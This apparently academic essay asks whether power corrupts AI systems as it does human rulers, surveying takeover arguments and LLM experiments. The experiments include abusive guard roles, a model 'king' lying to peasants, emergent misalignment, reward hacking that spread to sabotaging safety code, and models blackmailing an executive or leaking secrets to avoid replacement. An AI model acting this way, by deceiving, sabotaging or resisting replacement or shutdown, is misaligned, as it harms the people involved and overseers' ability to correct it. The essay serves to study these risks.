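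A change in people's options fits these results better than a hidden drive does. In some studies, people with more to gain took more, though many still declined. About a fifth of the most powerful leaders in the first Swiss study chose an unselfish option, as did about half in the repetition. A defender of Yudkowsky could fairly reply that twenty minutes in charge of three strangers is nothing like becoming chief, so it might not trigger a response that evolved for chiefs.

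### Power as a tool and power as a pleasure

Even if Yudkowsky is right about humans, AI systems might still seek power because of instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on human evolution. Someone who has to get into a locked building will want the key without having an inborn desire for keys. An AI system could want power in the same way, and people who lost out would care little that it didn't enjoy having it.

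A related objection is that moral rules are partly a way for people of roughly equal strength to settle conflicts without fighting, since each does better by keeping the rules than by risking a fight. An agent strong enough to win every fight loses that reason, whether it is a human or an AI. This is a serious argument against the disanalogy, because it makes corruption depend on relative strength rather than on evolved drives. But it applies only to agents who behave morally because they benefit from the arrangement. Parents are far stronger than their babies, for example, and they usually still treat them morally.

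This difference between humans and AI therefore protects against one motive but not the other. Marcos acted on both. He spent his secret fortune on things he enjoyed, but jailing Aquino helped him stay in office, whatever he wanted the office for. An AI system without evolved drives would have no use for luxury, and probably none for humiliating people, but it could still have reasons to disable anyone able to stop it.

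An AI without the human pleasure in power would lack one motive for cruelty, but it might also lack a reason to keep people alive, whereas a dictator who enjoys being obeyed needs subjects. In the discussion under *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, an essay covered below, one contributor argues that most human desires beyond the physical ones involve other people, even if the desire is only to see them cower. Another replies that a dictator might be content with artificial companions, who could be funnier and more attractive than any human, in which case he would need us no more than a machine would.

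### The case for trusting AI more than human rulers

Some writers suggest that if humans have a flaw that designers need not build into machines, it might be safer to give power to machines than to people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, raised this possibility in a series of short essays in 2018. He wrote that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people, which he called "human safety problems", and that AI designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe.

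Dai's argument relies less on evolved ambition than on how human values might fail in unfamiliar situations. Image-recognition software can fail badly on pictures unlike those it was trained on, and Dai sees no reason why human values should be different. People formed their moral instincts in a narrow range of circumstances. He asks, for example, whether it would be acceptable to switch off a computer game in which creatures that seem to have feelings had evolved by accident, and whether saving the game first would matter. Few people would trust their first reaction to these questions. Even an AI that did what its users wanted could give them power faster than their morals could adapt, or persuade them of a bad idea with an excellent argument.

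Dai saw two possible remedies. Designers could transfer power from humans to AI systems built to be safe from the start, or they could build systems that help people reflect more carefully. He also sketched a combination, in which an AI's ultimate standard would be what people would conclude under ideal conditions. The AI would learn from real people only to estimate those conclusions, and it might be able to stop relying on those people if they became corrupt.

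Dai's disanalogy differs slightly from Yudkowsky's. For Dai, a ruler goes bad because he has met a situation that his upbringing did not prepare him for, and an AI system may go bad because it has met one that its training did not cover. That would be a shared cause of the kind premise 4 needs, which would make the history of rulers more relevant to AI. The comparison would not apply only if designers had made a system unusually safe.

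Other researchers accepted that people behave badly in some circumstances but doubted the remedy. One could not see how to build a safe AI without relying on humans to define good behaviour, which would bring in their flaws too. Dai answered that designers could rely on humans to varying degrees, and that the problem's difficulty did not justify neglecting it. Another critic distrusted reflection because a grand theory may imply that someone should kill a whole class of people, when their gut feeling is that this is wrong. Dai replied that people should use feeling and reasoning to check each other, since either can go wrong alone.

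In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organization Forethought, asks whether a takeover by humans or by AI would be worse if one had to happen. He argues that evolution favoured selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and that people still profit from it during their own lives. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI system constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

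But neither an average AI nor an average person would seize the world. Davidson recognizes that this matters more for AI, because nobody knows much about what values future systems will have. To illustrate with invented scores for how good an agent's values are, suppose 90% of possible AI systems score 80 and 10% score −50, while 90% of people score 40 and 10% score 0. The average is 67 for AI and 36 for humans. But if only the worst tenth of each would take over, the AI scores −50 and the human scores 0, so the human is better.

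Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the problem. He argues that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its respect for rules and for other people's freedom, and less on how good its long-term aims are. If an AI system took over, its developers would have failed to teach it restraint, but it might still have fairly good aims. A human who took over would probably be unusually self-obsessed and might be vengeful or sadistic. He allows that such a person might behave better once firmly in charge, because cruelty would no longer be useful. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

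He also acknowledges a weakness in his argument. Developers increasingly train AI systems on long tasks with automatic scoring, such as writing software, and this rewards productivity more than kindness. A system trained this way might develop an urge to make progress minute by minute and little interest in anything else.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Davidson was right only if alignment is easy, and that more training by results would probably make it hard. Davidson had meant to compare the two takeovers regardless of their likelihood, but Hubinger's point still applies, because the difficulty of alignment affects how bad an AI's values would be as well as whether it takes over. Others objected that systems in training often learn goals different from those their trainers intended, and that good behaviour in today's chatbots proves little about their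 goals. One contributor cited an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, cooperated about 65% of the time in a game where people cooperated 37% of the time, but the model had no use for the money it might have won by betraying its partner.

Critics also thought that humanity would have a better chance of recovering from a human tyrant. He would need sleep, other people could change his mind, and he would eventually die, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction. Davidson answered that a person who had seized power would ask a superintelligent AI how to keep it. One critic agreed and added that the AI might tell him how to become immortal.

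## Whether AI can pick up the human pattern from human text

An AI system could lack every drive that evolution gave humans and still behave as people do, because it learned from what people wrote.

### The imitation argument

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a 2021 conversation about preventing disaster from AI with general, human-like ability, Yudkowsky worried about training systems where bad thinking does no harm and then relying on them where it does. A reader's comment gave a reason to expect trouble even if developers managed to copy human kindness.

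Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a page of notes on Dai's idea that people have safety problems too, records one commenter's view that human friendliness is largely instrumental. People use it to cooperate with others of similar power, and it often breaks down when one of them gains much more. On this view, an AI that accurately copied this friendliness would turn unfriendly as its power grew. The commenter added that this could happen even if nobody manipulated the AI and it never improved itself.

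If this is right, it repairs premise 4, because AI systems would share the cause of rulers' bad conduct by having copied it. Soares fears that training will produce goals unlike human ones, whereas here the problem is that AI systems copy people too well.

The commenter was right to hedge the claims about people with "in large part" and "often". Many people look after animals and helpless relatives who can do nothing for them in return, and in the laboratory studies of power some leaders stayed unselfish when they could have gained by being selfish. A faithful copy of a typical person would include that kind of friendliness too.

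A system that imitates people might learn their habits or the reasons behind them. Suppose every training example shows polite dealings between equals. The system might learn the habit of politeness and keep it after gaining power, when many people would drop it. Or it might learn that some of the politeness depends on the other person being able to retaliate, and then it would change as people do. Human writing is also full of powerful people behaving badly, so a system trained on it could learn that part of the pattern directly.

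### From human text to a character

A network that learns to predict the next word has to learn how stories tend to continue. To continue a chronicle about a general who has just arrested his rivals, it needs some grasp of what such generals usually do next. It can learn this from Tacitus, *Macbeth*, newspaper reports on Marcos, and *Animal Farm*, in which the pigs who lead a revolt against a farmer end up living like him. Its training text also includes accounts of Washington's resignation and thousands of essays that quote Acton.

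Text probably exaggerates how often rulers go bad, because writers find tyrants more interesting than honest presidents who retire on time. A model trained on that text could learn the exaggerated rate.

A novelist can write a convincing tyrant without being tyrannical, and the same could be true of a language model. But after the first stage of training, a model has no settled character of its own and can continue a swindler's letter as easily as a saint's. Developers then train it to answer as one particular character, usually a helpful and honest assistant, by rewarding answers that fit. The other characters remain available to some extent, and a user can often bring one out by assigning the model a role. *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, by thezvi, quotes Jake Eaton, who works at Anthropic, calling language models "so human-shaped and human shapeable". Being human-shaped supports the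 argument that models pick up the human pattern by imitation, though being shapeable supports that argument's critics.

### Language models in charge of others

*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) takes its setting from the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which college students played guards and prisoners until the organizers stopped it because of the guards' abuse. That experiment is poor evidence about people, because recordings later showed the organizers had urged guards to be tough. In the AI version, one copy of a language model played a guard and another played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard spoke first and last, with ten messages to the prisoner's nine.

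The researchers told some guards to be abusive and others to be respectful, and gave the rest no personality. They ran 2,000 conversations with five models but dropped two models that kept mixing up the roles, which left 993 usable conversations. Software then rated each message for toxicity, harassment and violence.

Guards were almost always more toxic than prisoners. Telling the guard to be abusive raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points compared with giving it no personality, and telling it to be respectful lowered the share by about 12. Guards with no assigned personality still became abusive in many conversations. A peaceful prisoner raised the share of toxic messages from the guard by about 7 points.

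Something in the role of a prison guard was therefore enough to bring out abuse, as the imitation argument would predict. The timing fits drift in office less well. In most conversations with persistent abuse, the abuse stayed level or peaked early and then fell. The guards seem to have started out abusive because of the part they were playing, rather than growing worse as they held power. Nineteen messages is also very little time to grow worse.

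Models also seem to copy how people behave at the bottom of a hierarchy. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent asked another for something that a model ought to refuse. Agents were more likely to comply when assigned the lower status, much as people obey superiors.

A game with less of a story produced different results. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four copies of a model share a pool of 120 dollars. In each of up to twelve rounds, every player may take up to 30 dollars, and the remainder doubles, up to the original 120. The group can therefore take 60 dollars a round without shrinking the pool. If less than 12 dollars remains, the game ends. In the version with a king, three peasants choose first. The king sees what they took and may then take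 everything left.

Borah tested eleven models. Equal players usually kept the pool going for all twelve rounds. The share of runs that lasted that long fell by about 35% when one player was a boss, who chose last but had the same 30-dollar limit. It was about 73% lower than with equal players when one player was a king.

The models differed widely in how much they took as king, so if they were imitating people, several did it poorly. In the first round, 19 human kings had taken 18.16 dollars on average. GPT-4o took 17.40, o3 took 12.60 and GPT-5 took 25.80, while Llama-3.3-70B took 60 and GPT-4o-mini took 72.60.

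The word "king" mattered little. Borah reran the game with two of the models, calling the players "Agent D" and "Agent A" instead of king and peasant. GPT-4o-mini still took about 98% of what was left and GPT-4o still took 30%, almost the same as before. If the models had been acting out stories about kings, their behavior should have changed when the story was removed. They appear to have been responding to the rules of the game, so the result is closer to a change in the options available to them than to a character borrowed from human text.

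Much of the greed was also poor judgement, because a king who empties the pool in the first round ruins himself along with everyone else. GPT-4o-mini's four players together earned about 42 dollars in the game with a king, while each player earned about 258 dollars in the game between equals. All six models that Borah quizzed separately could usually tell that restraint would earn more over several rounds, but some of them did not act on it.

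GPT-4o came closest to instrumental friendliness, good treatment that lasts only while it benefits the one giving it. In runs that reached the last round, GPT-4o's king and o3's king took little until that round, then took a large share. In the last round, the king has no future rounds to protect, and he gains 25 cents for every extra three dollars he takes, because he keeps one dollar and loses 75 cents from his share of the remainder. His three peasants lose 75 cents each, or 2.25 dollars in all, which is nine times his gain. People also tend to cooperate less near the end of repeated games.

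In another version, the king told the peasants how much the pool held before they chose. Across six models, the king gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. GPT-4o, the most restrained of the six across all the games with a ruler, gave a false figure in all 40 of its rounds.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had models compete for an office. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round and could put some into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the agents shared it equally. Each token contributed helped the group but returned only 0.32 to the agent that gave it, so an agent could earn more by keeping its own tokens. One agent served as manager, with a budget for punishing and rewarding the others, and the group held an election every five rounds.

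When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered other agents private deals. When it paid five extra tokens a round, every model except GPT-4o offered them. Groups whose members all ran the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. The voters were copies of the manager and may simply have been satisfied, so this isn't necessarily like a ruler clinging to office. A model's behavior without power was a poor guide to how well it managed. Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of its turns when nobody could punish it, yet groups with Grok as manager earned nearly as much as groups with Claude, the best manager.

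*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) reports the experiment closest to government. Models played institutions such as a treasury and a parliament under three invented political systems, and a separate model checked the transcripts for corruption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was never severely corrupt under the system with shared authority and collective oversight, but it was in 40% of runs under a federal system. GPT-5 mini was severely corrupt in 10% of runs under the shared-authority system, 17% under the federal one and 50% under the third, labelled communist. The small model Qwen3.5-4B was severely corrupt in every run under all three.

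Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of authority usually mattered more than which model held it, except where a model was corrupt under every structure. They warn against treating the systems as descriptions of real countries. Removing the political labels made little difference with GPT-5 mini, the only model they tested this on, just as removing the word "king" had made little difference with Borah's models.

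Power did not always lead to harm in these simulations. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of GPT-4 agents shared a resource and elected a leader. These groups were better off and lasted longer than groups without a leader.

### How narrow training can spoil a whole character

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed a model's situation but not its parameters. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues changed the parameters by training GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that had security holes, without telling the user. None of the examples mentioned anything else, such as politics, violence or power.

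The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI. One published answer to a question about what it would do as ruler of the world included the mass killing of opponents. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly bad behavior that emerges from narrow bad training.

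A control experiment kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, so it depended on what the code implied about whoever had written it.

One explanation is that training teaches the model which character it is playing. A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model starts out 99% committed to a helpful character and 1% to a malicious one. The helpful character gives an unsuspecting user insecure code 1% of the time, by mistake, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one example of this, the model would be 34% committed to the malicious character, and after two, 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often, so the examples would not change the model's commitments. Real networks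 do not perform this calculation, and real training takes many more examples, but this explanation would account for the result of the control experiment.

Follow-up work supports this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside misaligned models that resembled a toxic character. Models misbehaved more when the researchers strengthened this pattern and less when they weakened it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Another group produced the same kind of broad misbehaviour, in up to 40% of answers, by training models on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips and dangerous suggestions about sport.

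A later Anthropic study replaced the planted examples with something closer to ordinary training. Researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a good score. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in about 12% of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

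These researchers showed that a model's bad conduct in one area can spread to other areas, which is one way an official's first small bribe might lead to something worse. None of them gave a model power and saw its conduct worsen as a result. An AI agent could change in this way if it kept learning on the job and got better scores for bending a rule. An agent whose parameters stay fixed could not, though it might still continue a pattern it finds in its own record, as the agents Arike and colleagues tested seem to have done.

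### Training against the pattern

Human writing also contains warnings that power corrupts. A model trained on accounts of Marcos has also been trained on Acton, constitutions and arguments for term limits. But these warnings don't guarantee good conduct, since many corrupt rulers had presumably heard them. Predictions that powerful agents go bad might even encourage a model to behave that way, if it applies them to itself.

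There is some evidence that what people write about AI affects how models behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers varied how much of a small model's early training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. So the human pattern in the text affects the model, and developers can change the text.

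They can also shape the character afterwards. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. In it, Anthropic warns Claude that power can distort judgment and concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. An earlier version was a list of separate principles, but Anthropic came to think that models need to understand the reasons behind principles to judge well in new situations. Anthropic is betting that explained values will generalize better than bare rules, and the thesis is a reason to doubt that.

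Some models already decline to help people who want too much power. In one *PowerBench* (2026) request, the head of a national records commission wants to take the authority to settle contested facts away from a citizens' assembly. Of 24 models, 18 refused to advise him. But refusing to help someone else seize authority is easier than restraining oneself, because the model gives up nothing by refusing.

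How much such training can do depends on whether its situations resemble the ones the model will later face. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 30% chance of developing a character that is good whatever its power, a 60% chance of one that is good only while others can punish it, and a 10% chance of one that is openly bad. Training on ordinary conversations rules out the openly bad character, but the other two behave alike in those conversations, so the chance of the reliably good one rises only to 33%.

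The developers now reward good behaviour in exercises where the model seems to hold unchecked power. If the second character would behave well in only 20% of such exercises, one exercise raises the probability of the reliably good character to 71%, and a second raises it to 93%. If the second character usually recognizes an exercise and behaves well in 90% of them, the same two exercises raise the probability only to 38%. This is the King Lear problem, and adding more exercises of the same kind helps very slowly.

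Imitation may also matter less as developers come to rely more on training by results, because conduct will then depend more on what earns a good score and less on what people wrote. This weakens the commenter's argument, but it doesn't make the systems safer, because they could lose the kinder habits they learned from people along with the worse ones.

### Whether playing a ruler predicts ruling

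The prison and the kingdom are relevant to deployed agents even though a prompt assigned the models their parts, because companies also use prompts to tell their agents what job they hold. Albania went further in 2025 and appointed an AI program, Diella, as a minister to tackle corruption. If an agent with access to a real budget starts behaving like the corrupt officials in its training text, it can misuse the money even if it is only playing a part.

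Bad conduct in these simulations therefore shows that a model can produce the pattern and helps identify what triggers it, such as a guard's role, a salary or an uncapped share. It doesn't establish how often the same thing would happen in a real job. The payoffs had no real value, the rules made it obvious that the agents were in a game, and changing one word in a guard's personality moved the results by tens of percentage points. Many of the models were also small or old by late-2026 standards.

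Good conduct in one simulated office is less informative, because the model may have learned to behave well with power or may lack a reason to misbehave in that game. GPT-4o, for example, never offered a private deal for the manager's job, but as king it misled its peasants in every round.

All of these agents had authority over other agents, but the researchers could end any run at any time. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how a model treats weaker parties, but much less about what it would do when nobody could correct it.

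A company could test this more realistically by giving the same agent the same job with real money, in amounts the company could afford to lose, and varying only whether anyone checked the accounts. This would still leave out the case that worries Soares most, an agent capable enough to stop the company from checking.

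## Fear of rivals and the effect of secure power

Marcos may have jailed Aquino in 1972 because seven years in power had made him worse, or because he was about to lose that power. Acton's maxim covers both explanations, but they lead to opposite predictions about a ruler whom nobody can remove. He should behave worst of all if having power corrupts people, but he should have little reason left to harm anyone if the fear of losing power corrupts them.

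An AI system that people could no longer stop would be like a ruler whose power is secure. The comparison therefore supports the thesis only if holding power is itself what causes rulers to drift.

### Why rulers have reason to fear

Dictators have most to fear from the people around them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths and constitutional handovers such as elections. Insiders removed 205 of the 303 whose fall had a clear cause, or 68%. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

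Svolik explains this by the lack of a court that could enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies. If he takes more than his share, they can stop him only by threatening to overthrow him. He knows this, so he sees every capable general as a possible successor. Losing power can also be far worse for him than for a prime minister, who can return to private life.

A dictator also has trouble finding out who his enemies are. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, tells how Greek cities sent the emperor Nero all their prizes for lyre playing, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Frightened subjects praise their ruler whatever they think of him, so the more he threatens them, the less he learns about their real views. Wintrobe infers that a dictator with greater power has "more reason" to be afraid.

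*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) checks this inference with a mathematical model. To illustrate its logic with invented numbers, suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular. If he is popular, the public always cheers. If he is unpopular, people still cheer 10% of the time in a mild regime and 90% of the time in a harsh one. A ruler who hears cheering can then be 87% confident that he is popular if his regime is mild, but only 43% confident if it is harsh.

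The ruler can call out his security forces, which keeps him in power at some expense, or he can trust that the public's cheers are sincere. In a mild regime, his opponents also believe the cheers and leave him alone. In a very harsh one, he always calls out the forces because they are already on the payroll and cheap to use. Rulers in between may trust the cheers and lose power. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu expected support from a crowd in Bucharest, but it jeered him, and he was executed four days later.

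In this model, Wintrobe's conclusion fails for the harshest rulers, who stay in power by using force against threats that may not exist. A ruler can therefore become more repressive because he knows too little, without becoming crueller.

Fear can also make rulers behave better. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that leaders extend freedoms when they mainly fear a popular revolt and concentrate power when they mainly fear their own elite. Anyone who blames drift in office on fear therefore has to say which fear is responsible.

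### Purges come when coups are unlikely

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to dismiss or demote officers who might threaten them when the risk of a coup was below its usual level in their country. If fear of the elite made rulers worse, we would expect the opposite. Sudduth identified these purges from news reports on 438 leaders of 111 countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders carried them out in about one year out of ten, and the lower the risk of a coup, the higher the rank of the officers they removed.

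A purge can provoke a coup. In 1971 President Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army chief, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf and lost power to him within a day.

Suppose a group of officers has a 10% chance of carrying out a successful coup this year and would have a 40% chance next year. If the ruler's purge cuts next year's chance to 15%, the officers still do better to wait. If their chances were instead 40% this year and 10% next year, they would already have reason to strike at once, and the ruler would be foolish to give them another.

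Sudduth argues that a ruler is especially safe just after he has taken power in a coup, because his success shows other officers how many armed men support him. The odds of a purge were about three times as high under new leaders who had taken power in a coup as under other new leaders. This figure excludes punishment of officers who had fought against the coup. Gaafar Nimeiry, who seized power in Sudan in 1969, removed three of his fellow plotters within months. One of them later tried to overthrow Nimeiry, but other officers refused to join, and Nimeiry's side executed him.

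Sudduth's finding complicates the fear explanation without refuting it. Fear still provides the motive, because a ruler who expected no more coups would have no need to purge anyone. Temporary safety gives a ruler the opportunity to purge, and he uses it because he expects the danger to return. Leaders who had survived a failed coup also had about twice the odds of carrying out a purge. Fear would explain that, but so would opportunity, since a failed coup weakens the plotters.

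Purges are only part of the conduct that matters here. Many of the purged officers were dismissed rather than killed, and some really were plotting.

Svolik's "established autocrats" come closest to lasting security. These are dictators whose allies can no longer credibly threaten them, such as Stalin after the purges of the late 1930s and Mao after 1958. The evidence is mixed on whether such rulers ease off once they feel safe. Soviet courts and police sentenced about 680,000 people to death in 1937 and 1938 and only a few thousand in 1939, but the camps and labour colonies held more prisoners in the early 1950s than ever before. Mao's policies after 1958 led to a famine that killed tens of millions, and in 1966 he began the Cultural Revolution, turning young militants against his own party.

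Neither Stalin nor Mao felt entirely safe. In his last months, Stalin had his doctors arrested as suspected murderers, and Mao was partly trying to win back influence he had lost because of the famine. Augustus is a better example of security calming a ruler, since he killed far fewer people once he had no serious rival. Three careers are too few to show which pattern is usual.

### Herd's argument that secure power "probably purifies"

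Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, thinks cases like these cannot settle the question because no ruler has ever been truly secure. His 2026 essay, mentioned earlier, is about giving one person control of a superintelligent AI that obeys orders. He accepts that power and cruelty have gone together in history, but he blames the competition for power and the danger of losing it. He thinks secure power "probably purifies".

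A ruler with completely secure power would face no threat. Past monarchs risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they lost their thrones, and even the strongest could not prevent their own deaths. Herd thinks people's conduct and character depend heavily on how safe they believe they are, so someone completely safe would lose most of their reasons for suspicion and cruelty.

The ruler would also have no need to take anything from anyone. Herd gives the example of serfdom in Russia, where he thinks most nobles mistreated serfs for money rather than pleasure, and some of the worst abuse came from nobles facing ruin. He says he knows about the period only from asking AI models. Extreme wealth would also make generosity easier, because each extra unit of money would matter less to the ruler. In the earlier model of a corrupt ruler, a secure man stole because each unit was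 worth 1 to him and his concern for the public was only 0.4. If he were so rich that a unit was worth only 0.3 to him, the same concern would be enough to stop him.

Finally, the ruler could get honest advice. Herd attributes many deaths under dictators to ignorance and incompetence, citing the Ryazan affair as an example. He expects a superintelligent adviser to tell the truth unless the ruler explicitly asks for flattery.

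Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% if one powerful person gains such control and keeps it. He gives a 1–10% chance that the people most likely to gain it would produce a terrible outcome, for example because they are sadists. He also accepts that the struggle for power favours bad people and makes them worse before they win.

These figures are guesses. Herd writes that no one has ever held a position much like this one, and that his own predictions are no more reliable than historical intuition. He would rather nobody built such an AI until people understood the problem better. He prefers one ruler mainly by comparison with a world in which many people have AI systems that can invent new weapons.

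### Objections to Herd

Herd published a shorter version of his case in a debate with a pseudonymous writer, whose best example is Leopold II, king of Belgium and personal ruler of the Congo. Leopold treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years, so neither his age nor his character can explain the difference. But he had different amounts of power over the two groups.

Herd can answer that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligent AI would not need forced labour to get it. His opponent replies that being useless to a ruler does not protect people either. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans and drove them off their land. A ruler with the means to be generous might direct his generosity to new creatures that he liked better than people.

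The opponent also doubts that the ruler would get honest advice, because rulers have always liked people who agree with them and would want the same from an AI. An obedient AI that flattered the ruler could let him drift further from reality than any courtier.

Some readers thought security might not improve anyone. One commenter argued that people usually grow morally through difficulty and discomfort, and that comfort makes them complacent. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who got everything he asked for, faced no challenge unless he requested one, and matured mentally only if he chose to. The child's character would depend on his whims, and the commenter thought an adult with unlimited power could be just as unpredictable.

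Herd expects that a ruler given centuries will eventually reflect and improve. The same commenter pointed out that he might first make some other wish that prevents this. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1% chance of asking his AI to help him become a better person, and a 3% chance of asking for a change that leaves him permanently content as he is. The longer he lives, the more likely he is to make one of these wishes, but his chance of making the better one first never exceeds one in four.

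Another commenter noted that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture and opinion to protect his reputation. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but replied that social anxiety is far milder than the fear of torture, and that the easiest way for such a ruler to become popular would be to give people what they want.

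In answer to the point about complacency, Herd said that the ruler would not need to change. Herd argued that most people feel more goodwill than ill will toward others, so the ruler would only have to tell his AI to make people's lives better. Unlike the argument about purification, this one relies on the ruler being decent at the start, so the selection of ruthless people for high office counts against it more directly.

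Purification, as Herd describes it, is also risky. He expects a secure ruler to make his beliefs and values more consistent, which would be good if they were good on balance but very bad if they were not, since a cruel ruler would become reliably cruel.

### How an AI system could resist without feeling fear

Herd's argument is about a human ruler, and the calming effect of safety presumably depends on human emotions. An AI system may feel no fear, but it could still have reasons to protect itself.

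The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out these reasons in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, because it cannot win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the broader idea instrumental convergence.

An AI agent whose only goal is to restore a forest would have a reason to resist shutdown, retraining and rivals, even though it would not fear any of them. If its owners shut it down, nobody may plant the remaining trees. If they retrain it to sell timber, it will later cut the trees down, which is bad by its current standards. If a rival agent buys the land first, there will be no forest to restore.

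Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power apply here too. For example, an agent that also wants its owners to remain in charge has a reason to accept shutdown, even if that leaves its work on the forest unfinished.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simplified worlds, the best strategy for most goals keeps more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on allows it to reach any one of three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and shutdown comes first in only six. An agent with a randomly chosen ranking therefore has a 75% chance of preferring to stay on.

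However, developers do not choose a system's goals at random. If training made a system 90% likely to rank shutdown first when its owners asked for it, the system would have only a 10% chance of resisting, even though 18 of the 24 rankings would still favour resistance. The theorem also assumes that the system plans perfectly and fully understands its world. Turner has since warned against using the theorem as evidence about systems trained with current methods.

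In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár adapted the theory to account for training. They assumed that a system had learned one of the goals that would have earned it the same rewards during training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that such a system would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. The proof reflects a central worry behind the thesis, that good scores in training do not determine which goal a system will pursue in other situations. How much the proof applies to real systems depends on whether training favours some of those goals over others.

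The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence. He found that agents with random desires tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, keep their desires unchanged and give them more choices later. He did not find a general preference for acquiring resources or for self-preservation, and thought his results gave at best weak support to the prediction of a catastrophe.

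### Models threatened with replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies in a fictional office. In the best-known scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent that afternoon. When the agent's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

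The researchers then changed the agents' reasons to misbehave. When the agents faced neither replacement nor a conflict over their goals, none of them tried blackmail. When they faced replacement by a model that would pursue the same goal, some still did. In another scenario, some agents leaked secret documents to a competitor when their goal conflicted with the company's, even though nobody threatened to replace them. So either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could be enough to cause harmful conduct.

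The version in which the successor has the same goal is the most informative about instrumental convergence. An agent that cared only about its assigned goal should not mind being replaced by an equally able agent with that goal. The agents that blackmailed the executive anyway may have had some other goal, or they may have been imitating how threatened people behave.

These scenarios were also highly artificial. The researchers left the agents few other ways to prevent the replacement and placed the compromising emails where the agents would find them. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

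*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, concluded that the misbehavior was largely due to imitation. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so it did not prepare the model to act as an agent. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

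The effect of retraining supports this explanation. Further training on documents about Anthropic's values for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. If the blackmail had come from careful planning toward a goal, it is less clear why such stories would have reduced it.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests, one of them about blackmail, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI declined, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical problems, worked equally well.

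Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like those in the replacement test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. A low score on the test therefore does not show that a model would accept replacement in every situation.

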